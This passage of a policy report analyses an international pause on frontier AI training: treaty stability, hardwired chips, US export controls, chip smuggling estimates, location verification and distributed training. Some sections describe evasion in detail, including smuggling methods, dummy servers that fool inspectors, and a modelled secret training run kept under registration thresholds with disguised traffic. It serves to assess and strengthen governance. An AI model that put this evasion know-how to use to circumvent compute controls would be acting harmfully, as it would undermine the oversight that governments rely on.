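The left side is the expected loss from discovery, and the right side is the gain from cheating. Suppose T − R and R − P are equal. If inspectors always discover cheating within a year, a government will cooperate even if it values next year only half as much as this one. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it, the government must value next year at least 91% as much as this one. Better monitoring can therefore make up for impatience, within limits. Eichengreen and his co-authors admit that American and Chinese leaders may not be patient enough.

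The formula assumes that the other side can still retaliate, which might not be true if cheating produced a superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the two countries and finds that, if they are equally capable, the pause holds only if the lead a cheater needs for a decisive advantage is long enough. The pause also gets harder to sustain over time, because the world's computing power keeps growing and a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner.

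A hardwired pause would do better on this point than the kind of pause in the model because it would stop the number of training-capable chips from growing, but it would not stop training methods from improving.

Timing may also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Evenly matched firms pause if their models are not too far ahead of what safety research can handle, and race if the gap is larger. The paper suggests the same might be true of the United States and China. If so, a long pause becomes harder to agree on the longer they wait.

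Some critics doubt that governments can agree on anything of this kind. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is itself the main argument against an AI treaty modelled on it, while Eichengreen and his co-authors think the history of nuclear arms shows that an agreement is worth trying. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, nobody can uninvent knowledge that has spread, and frontier capability is hard to verify. The difficulty of verification is a weaker objection to a hardwired pause than to a ban on capabilities, because inspectors would check chips and factories.

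The study covers only the case in which both governments want a pause and can verify that the other is pausing. Fithian thinks outsiders could slow a superpower that refused, but that making it stop would be much harder. Holliday suggests the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also favours pausing first and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

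### Why "a decade or more" depends on training methods

Eichengreen and his co-authors say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Rough numbers are enough to check their reasoning. Suppose a run like Astra's takes 100,000 chips today and someone has hidden a smaller number. The table shows how many years would pass before the hidden chips could repeat the run in the same four to six months.

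| Fall in the computation needed | With 10,000 hidden chips | With 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| To a third every year | 2 years | 4 years |
| To a third every two years | 4 years | 8 years |
| To a third every ten years | 21 years | 42 years |

The first row uses the recent rate cited in MIRI's treaty paper. The last row assumes that progress slows to a tenth of that rate, the upper end of Scher's guess for a world where frontier research is a crime. For the pause to last ten years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 26% a year against 10,000 hidden chips, or 58% a year against 1,000.

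Krueger's figure of 99.9% helps show which column is more realistic. For every 10 million H100-equivalents in the world, the missing 0.1% would be 10,000. They would probably be scattered among many owners, and a government would have to gather them secretly to use them. A government willing to wait about four years could finish the same run with a tenth as many chips.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect. A copy of Astra would add little danger in a world that already has it, and Eichengreen and his co-authors expect a significantly more capable model to need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Still, at the recent rate of improvement, even a tenfold margin would last only about two years.

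The pause itself would slow progress somewhat, because companies would have less reason to look for better training methods and researchers would have fewer chips to test them on. But Barnett found that many useful experiments need only a handful of chips, and the hardwired pause would still allow them. Making the pause last ten years therefore seems to require either a nearly complete register or some limit on research like the one in MIRI's treaty.

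The old chips would also remain useful for a long time. An H100 stored in a warehouse will still be able to do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in 2036, and better methods would get more out of each operation. If owners sold their retired chips instead of handing them over for destruction, the phase-out would make the problem worse.

### What people could still do with approved models

An inference-only chip can't train a new model, but users can get better results from an old one by asking it the same question many times. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 87% of the time. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answers. Users can also let a model reason for longer, combine several models, or connect one to software that plans its work and remembers the results. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues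 that such methods can bring models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP up to frontier level on some tasks. The extra software runs on ordinary computers, so even a chip with fixed parameters wouldn't prevent people from using these methods. *The Closing Window* rates a loss of control through new approaches and extra inference computation as almost impossible to reverse.

Approved models could also help with AI research. Holliday points out that a model running on inference-only chips could not train its successor on them, which would close this route to recursive self-improvement. But the model could still look for better training methods, write the code and design chips, and someone with a few hidden training chips could then test the ideas. Scher suggests software that reads what people ask models to do and flags forbidden research. He warns that because inference needs relatively few chips,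 this monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all chips.

The pause would limit the scale of AI systems more firmly than it would limit research into better methods. By its end, the world could have ten years of better methods that nobody had yet used at full scale. Governments would then have to decide how quickly to let companies scale them up.

### Graphics and scientific computing

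The plan, as Holliday describes it, would ban the chips Nvidia makes for massive data centres. Phones and laptops would be unaffected, and gaming cards could probably stay on sale at first, though they can train small models too. The distinction between data-centre chips and gaming cards would be hard to maintain for decades. As methods improved, ever larger groups of gaming cards would become a concern, and regulators might want manufacturers to restrict those as well.

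A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected to the suggestion that phone and laptop chips might one day be unable to train AI, and said they bought AMD graphics cards because Nvidia had restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its own. Miners eventually got around Nvidia's restriction, which is a reason to build any limit on AI training into the circuits.

Scientists would lose more than gamers, since many of their simulations run on AI chips. Some of this work could go to the scientific preserves, but researchers would have to compete for time there and declare what they were doing. Some could move to other hardware. Reports cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describe LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that uses only general-purpose processors and ranked first on the TOP500 list in June 2026. Top-level scientific computing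 is therefore possible without AI chips, although many research groups would have to rewrite their programs.

LineShine also exposes a gap in the plan. A machine of its class does at least 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, equivalent to 1,000 H100s, and probably more at the low precision that AI uses. This is far too little to train a model like Astra in a few months today, but it might be enough after four years of progress at the recent rate.

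### Who would own the approved models

Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that the companies whose models governments approve could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. Nobody could train a competing frontier model for ten years, and customers whose chips had one company's model built in could not switch without buying new chips. The pause would also make such chips more attractive. Few buyers want them at present, because a better model comes out within months.

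A frozen model would also become outdated, because its knowledge would stop at the date of its training, though users could supply it with recent news. If someone found a way to make it help with cyberattacks, every chip that carried it would have the same weakness, and chip owners could only filter its inputs and outputs with other software. ETN notes that outdated models would be a particular problem for armed forces, because a frozen model is trained on past targets. Armed forces would probably ask for exemptions, which a rival would find hard to accept.

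Approving several competing models would weaken the monopoly, and governments could require their owners to license them at regulated prices. Open weights would weaken it further, since any chipmaker could build a model into its hardware, as Taalas did with Llama. However, anyone with hidden training chips could then start from a frontier model and improve it, which takes far less computation than training one from scratch.

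## American export controls as a test of withholding hardware

Both plans depend on withholding AI chips. The United States has been trying to withhold them from China since October 2022, the only large attempt so far to deny AI chips to a capable state. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decides which chips need a licence and which buyers can get one. The controls aim only to make the necessary hardware scarce and don't restrict what AI research Chinese researchers can do.

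### Four years of changing limits

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered AI chips, computers that contain them, and some of the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The second limit was a rate of data exchange with other chips of 600 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*.

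Nvidia responded with the H800, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has slower links, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres). This stops a designer from avoiding the limit by splitting one big chip into several small ones. The new rule had two tiers.

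| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS added the lower tier to catch chips that had escaped the first rule but were still useful for training advanced AI. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP just under 2,400, about 15% of the H100's. Chinese customers still bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s.

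BIS also tried to limit China's ability to make its own chips. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted customers. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging companies to check who was behind an order.

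President Trump's administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system published in the last days of President Biden's term. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, then lifted the requirement in July. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory.

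The resulting rule, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse such sales. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must show that it will ship no more than half as many chips to China as to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. A chip with more than four times the performance allowed in 2022 could now qualify for sale to China.

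In November 2026 BIS closed a large gap in its export controls. Chinese companies had been renting chips in other countries, which was generally legal. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. That is about 750 H100s, which would take about 50 years to repeat the training of Grok 4. Networked data centres count together, and the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. It exempts recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

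The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, and reports that BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on the parameters of advanced models.

### What got through

In 2023 journalists found Chinese sellers offering tens of banned chips at a time, some perhaps from stocks that predated the rules. By 2024 brokers were selling hundreds or thousands. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The estimate is extrapolated from reported cases, and the true number could be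 anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Sellers told reporters that they used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. Their chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks.

Demand for smuggled chips rose when the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally in about three months, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts to roughly 24,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, because smuggled chips must be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China. Counting alleged diversions and adjusting for undetected ones gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by their likely sales gave 700,000. The combined estimate appears below with two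 others.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates aren't independent, since ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Their ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes about three quarters does, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though most have not been tried in court and some of the chips may never have reached China.

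More than half of that total comes from two companies. Prosecutors accuse people affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, although the indictment specifies only $510 million that reached China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

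On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), officials accuse him of selling AI servers to the Chinese government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where they needed no licence, and freight companies then sent them on to China. One order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or some 8,500 H100s if each server held eight.

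Lui's servers also contained RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 chips, which Nvidia makes for gaming (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026, *5G CATS*). Other governments have begun to prosecute too. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that nine people faced indictment in Taiwan in September over exports of a newer Nvidia chip.

Enforcement has been thin. Grunewald and Fist counted six American export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and said that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly prevented BIS from investigating inside China. They calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget. Selling the chips is legal once they are in China.

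### How far the controls held China back

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips gave China about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its computing power and 3% of the world's. That implies China had about 2 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents, or 9%. xAI alone had about as much computing power as the smuggled chips provided. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, so their developers had more computing power available than the 9% share suggests.

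Chinese factories made a small part of the world's supply of AI chips. Together with legal imports, they had provided China with about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by then. Imported H20s made up about 220,000 of these, so Chinese factories can have supplied at most a million, and probably much less, since China had also bought other chips legally. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes the main Chinese AI chip, Huawei's Ascend, and American officials have investigated whether TSMC made some as well. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

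Chinese chipmakers have kept improving despite the controls on manufacturing equipment. McGuire (2025) told a House committee that only restrictions on all of China would work, because bans on named companies cannot keep up with new factories and complicated ownership. In February 2026, the chairmen of two House committees asked for tighter rules as China appeared to be making breakthroughs that Washington had long tried to prevent, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026).

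Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close to American ones. Scher and his colleagues put the gap at about six months in late 2025. This is less surprising given that training Grok 4 took the equivalent of 40,000 H100s for a year, or 2% of China's stock. A company that can gather that many chips can train a frontier model, but it will have fewer left for experiments and for serving customers, where the shortage probably does more harm.

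It is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused. American companies spend more on data centres and would probably have had more chips anyway. China also worsened its shortage by restricting imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed them again. China's efforts to build a chip industry predate the controls, since the government adopted a national policy for it in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the controls disrupted access to the best chips and clearly accelerated the drive for self-reliance, but made limited progress towards constraining Chinese AI.

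DeepSeek's success with V3 is weak evidence of what a strict embargo would do, because the model was trained on H800 chips, which were legal when Nvidia sold them. Chinese developers have also had smuggled and rented chips, and they can build on published research and open weights, which chip rules don't affect. The controls have probably deprived China of a good deal of computing power and delayed its developers by some months. Nobody has tested the effect of a consistent, well-enforced embargo.

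### Checking where a chip is

Most investigators have reconstructed smuggling from shipping and bank records, months or years later. Location verification would let a chip's seller or a regulator check where the chip is while it is running. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key it holds and sends back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

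Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and a smuggler has moved the chip to Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away. The reply will take at least 25 milliseconds, however good the smuggler's equipment is. If the chip is still in Kuala Lumpur, it can reply in a few milliseconds.

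Honest replies are sometimes slow because they pass through the owner's software and a busy network. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur occasionally needs 40 milliseconds to reply, the verifier may have to accept replies that slow, and the chip in Guangzhou will pass too. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio and the secret key inside the chip's package, and a private 5G transmitter at each approved site. In their simulations, the spread in honest reply times fell from about 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G to 2.6, and the verifier detected every chip that was 300 kilometres away. They simulated only one chip on an idle network, so the method may work less well in real data centres.

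The design would also enforce the result by giving a chip a short-term permit to compute after each successful check. Without a new permit, the chip would stop computing. A stolen chip would therefore be nearly useless, but every legitimate owner would depend on a regulator's server.

Simpler, software-based location checks could work on some existing chips, and Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS could require them regularly as a condition of export licences. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the timing method as highly effective and think it could be ready in about a year. However, it can't locate a chip that is still in its box, so smuggling would go unnoticed until the expected installation date. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes covering that stage by certifying distributors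 and allowing only approved shipping companies.

Location checks could also catch frauds that fool inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly filled a facility with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and one of them posed as a law firm assistant during the inspection. Dummy servers would fail a location check because they have no key to sign a reply. But the checks don't show what a chip is computing, and a chip in Malaysia would pass every check even while a Chinese company used it over the internet.

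### How much of this applies to a halt

Export controls can succeed despite a leak that would defeat a halt. The United States would keep a large lead even if 3% of the world's computing power, or 660,000 H100-equivalents, leaked. Under a halt, that much hardware could repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks if one owner had it all in one place. Even the 8,500 H100s that $300 million would buy could do it in under five years. Krueger's estimate that governments could control more than 99.9% of existing chips therefore looks optimistic, at least with the staff and methods that BIS has had.

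A halt would also have advantages that the controls lack. Smugglers have hidden their shipments in a huge legal trade, and under the hardwired pause the legal trade in training chips would eventually end. China would be a party to the agreement and would have its own reasons to close the black market, and inspectors could visit places that American officials cannot. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to try out the checks that a future AI agreement would need. The hardest case would be a government that signed the agreement and then bought chips secretly, because its own police would not be looking for the sellers. Prosecutors say China's government secretly bought chips from Lui.

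The controls have been unstable as well as leaky. In four years the United States has published a worldwide rule that it never enforced, restricted a chip and allowed its sale again within about three months, and raised the performance limit under which chips can qualify for sale to China from 4,800 to 21,000 TPP (total processing performance). Nvidia and AMD lobby against the restrictions. A treaty would be harder to change than a regulation, but it would have to survive the same pressures through several changes of government, with much more money at stake.

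The controls have had little effect on ordinary users so far, because they do not cover phones and most personal computers. The first rule targeted data centres, but a year later the limit also covered the RTX 4090, which Nvidia sold to gamers.

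## Training AI on scattered or modest hardware

Both halt plans, like the American export controls, depend on governments finding AI chips in large numbers. That works as long as nobody can train a powerful model without a large cluster. But researchers are learning to train a single model on many small machines connected by the internet, and they keep reducing the total computation needed for a given capability. As they succeed, a limit on large clusters would become ineffective.

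### How machines train a model over the internet

Chips in a data centre often train a model by each keeping a copy of it, reading different text and combining their gradients after every batch. The links between them carry hundreds of gigabits a second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that if home computers used this method to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, each exchange of gradients would take eight days, and the full training run of about 235,000 exchanges would take 5,000 years.

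In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site, called a node, trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps and then sends the other nodes only the overall change in its parameters. The nodes average these changes and all start the next round from the same updated model. They can also compress what they send by picking out the largest changes, rounding them to a few bits each, and saving the remainder to add to the next message.

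In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these techniques to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 nodes took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The nodes repeatedly trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so their chips were computing about 94% of the time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, and software tested each node's update on sample text before accepting it.

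Training this way wastes some computation because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If the trend continued, a run on 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a run in a data centre to produce an equally good model.

DiLoCo in its basic form also requires every node to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split the model instead. Each machine held one of seven consecutive groups of layers and passed its results to a machine that held the next group, and the gradients came back through the groups in reverse order. Over 40 days, machines belonging to 330 contributors trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Most of the machines had consumer graphics cards, and machines joined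 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. No contributor had the complete model, so an inspector who seized one machine would find only part of it.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered machines. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts many problems, a computer scores the answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most of the work is inference, which machines can do without constantly exchanging data. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

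Large companies may also spread training over several data centres, mainly to get enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates this from volunteers training over the internet, and the distinction matters for enforcing a halt. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would still use hundreds of megawatts, which inspectors could hardly miss, whereas volunteers' small nodes would be harder to find.

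### The largest runs so far

The table compares Grok 4's training run with four runs done over the internet. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Pluralis-8B come from the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as much |
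| Consilience, first run (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 19,000 times as much |

Prime Intellect's next project, INTELLECT-3, was larger than INTELLECT-2, but the company trained it in one place.

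Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B got 67% right on a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, and Llama-2-70B got 66%. The method works, but in early 2026 its models were almost three years out of date.

Epoch AI concludes that the networks training AI over the internet could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but will not catch up with the frontier this decade. The largest internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers would have to contribute an enormous number of chips. It bases its conclusion on two comparisons. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project ever, simulated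 proteins on people's own computers. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, which can't train AI, but the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That forecast assumes that the frontier keeps moving. Under a halt it would stand still, and networks growing 20-fold a year would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. But a halt would presumably also slow the networks, since MIRI's treaty would ban research into training outside monitored sites. The police could also find any network that recruits strangers in public.

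### A secret project in small clusters

A company or government that wanted to train in secret would not need volunteers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) tests the treaty that Rahman's colleagues at MIRI drafted by modelling a rich developer who tries to evade it. None of the developer's clusters exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, so none has to be registered, and they communicate over ordinary 100-megabit connections.

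In this model, two clusters costing $1.6 million in total could, within two years, exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 clusters and $31 million. Those clusters would contain 544 Nvidia GH200 chips, which match the H100's speed but have more memory. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui of selling many times that much hardware. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4,700 clusters and $3.8 billion, which only a large company or a government could afford.

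The larger runs would also produce worse models than efficient data centre runs using the same number of FLOP. A small cluster has little memory, so the developer has to train a fairly small model on far more text than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the model from the 10²⁶ FLOP run would be only as good as one from an efficient data centre run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A halt would itself make such slow training worthwhile. At present, a developer who trains for two years will finish behind a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. If these three improve each year by the factors h, g and s, the longest run that makes sense, in years, is

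T = 1 / (ln h + ln g + ln s).

Rahman puts the current annual growth factors at 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which makes the best length for a training run four and a half months. Under the treaty he assumes 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, which makes it two years. The evader can therefore do the same total computation with about a fifth as many chips, though informants and inspectors have longer to find the operation.

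Rahman based his efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of an AI model, but his largest scenarios have thousands of nodes. He also assumes that the developer can find enough good text, which might be hard for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. However, the Covenant-72B run, which finished after he had built the first version of his own model, went better than he had assumed. The finding that someone could pass 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP looks solid, but the cost of reaching 10²⁶ is much less certain.

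Monitoring internet traffic would probably not expose a distributed training project. Rahman calculates that each cluster would need less than 40 megabits a second, while an average American connection can upload 57, and the developer could encrypt the data and vary its timing. He has more confidence in chip registers, location checks and informants. Distributed training is inefficient and so needs more chips, which makes it harder to hide from a good register.

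He would also make owners register any cluster with a lot of memory, even if its chips are slow. An unregistered cluster could then hold only a small model, and splitting a large one between clusters would take more computation. Researchers are finding ways around this limit too. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a model with 2 billion parameters on 16 separate cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. That is a tiny model, but if the method scaled up, governments would have to lower the memory limit, and more owners of ordinary workstations would have to register them.

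### How quickly a limit on FLOP erodes

Even if governments found every hidden cluster, better methods would gradually make a fixed limit less useful. Let C be the computation that some capability takes today, B the most computation that a project can use, and g the factor by which better methods reduce the requirement each year. After t years the capability takes C/gᵗ. The project can reach it once this has fallen to B, which happens after

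t = ln(C/B) / ln g years.

The table uses Grok 4 as the benchmark, so C is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It shows how long it would be before a project could build an equally capable model within the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or with the 10²⁵ FLOP that Rahman's developer could use for $31 million.

| g | Where the figure comes from | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
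| 1.5 | Rahman's assumption for a world under the treaty | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| 3 | Estimate for 2012 to 2023 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 6 | Later estimate | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI researcher's best guess | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 60 | Top of MIRI's range for 2023 to 2025 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The limit of 10²⁴ would last 20 years only if g stayed below about 1.36, and 30 years only if it stayed below about 1.23. By every published estimate, progress has been much faster than that.

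The estimates disagree widely, however. Anson Ho reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own 2024 paper found a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64, and a 2025 paper he co-wrote found 6 by its main method and 20 by another. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher looked at more recent models and got 16 to 60. After allowing for the method's weaknesses, Scher settled on 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's rough guess is 10, and he thinks the true figure is probably between 2 and 50.

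The range is so wide because researchers have little data. Companies seldom publish how much computation they used, and tests of ability soon become too easy to compare old and new models. A line fitted through so few data points can give absurd results, and one implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year. Developers also tune their models to the tests, which makes progress look faster. Ho nevertheless finds it plausible that the computation required falls several-fold each year, partly because individual comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard test of knowledge, which implies that the requirement fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

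The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of when people could train such models at home. If a home computer has a fifth of an H100's capacity, it can do about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year of continuous training. It could produce a model as good as Grok 4 after about 11 years at g = 3, about five years at g = 10, and 30 years at Rahman's figure of 1.5. These projections are much less certain than those in the table, since progress may slow as the easy gains run out and a home computer may never have enough memory.

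### How much of this progress a halt would stop

A halt on large training runs would stop some of this progress even without a ban on research, because some methods work only at large scale. Ho describes a study that compared the transformer with an older kind of network. The transformer needed about a sixth as much computation for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the study extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, most of the total gain came from the transformer and from one later discovery about how much text to use for a model of a given size. Researchers who could train only small models might never have noticed how good these ideas were. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, though, which is a lot to infer from small experiments.

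A University of Chicago team reached a similar conclusion in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. They reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and confirm. Barnett's finding that many useful experiments need only a handful of chips seems to conflict with this, but both can be true if the many innovations that need little computation matter less than the few that need a lot.

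Better data may matter more than either. Ho thinks that much of the measured progress comes from cleaner text, text written by other models, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the large model's ability and took 3% as much computation to train. A halt on large training runs would do little to stop distillation, because the large models already exist. Distillation might let a small project copy Grok 4, but by itself it would not produce a model better than the ones it imitates.

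Nobody has measured what share of progress would survive. A halt that covered only the largest runs would probably reduce g but leave it well above 1.36. A research ban that slowed progress to a tenth of its present rate, the upper end of Scher's guess, would make every time in the table ten times as long. The treaty's limit would then last 27 years if g is now 10, and 15 years if it is 60. There is a strong case for MIRI's view that lasting control requires limits on research, but enforcement would have to be far better than it has been under the export controls.

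All these times are for a capability that already exists, so a secret copy would add little danger unless removing its safeguards let people do much more harm with it. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need. If it took 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods, for example, the treaty's limit would keep it out of reach for about 13 years at g = 3, or six at g = 10. The true number could be much higher or lower, and today's methods might not produce superintelligence at any scale.

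### Open weights

A halt would leave people with the models they already have. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Thousands of people may download a model within days of its release, and each copy works as well as the original. A government could order websites to remove the model, but would have no way to find the copies on private drives, including those in other countries.

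Even an unpublished model is hard to get rid of, because its developer trains it on many chips at once and saves many versions along the way. According to Barnett, nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone, even if the developer has deleted them all. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a cluster of only a few chips, which would not have to be registered.

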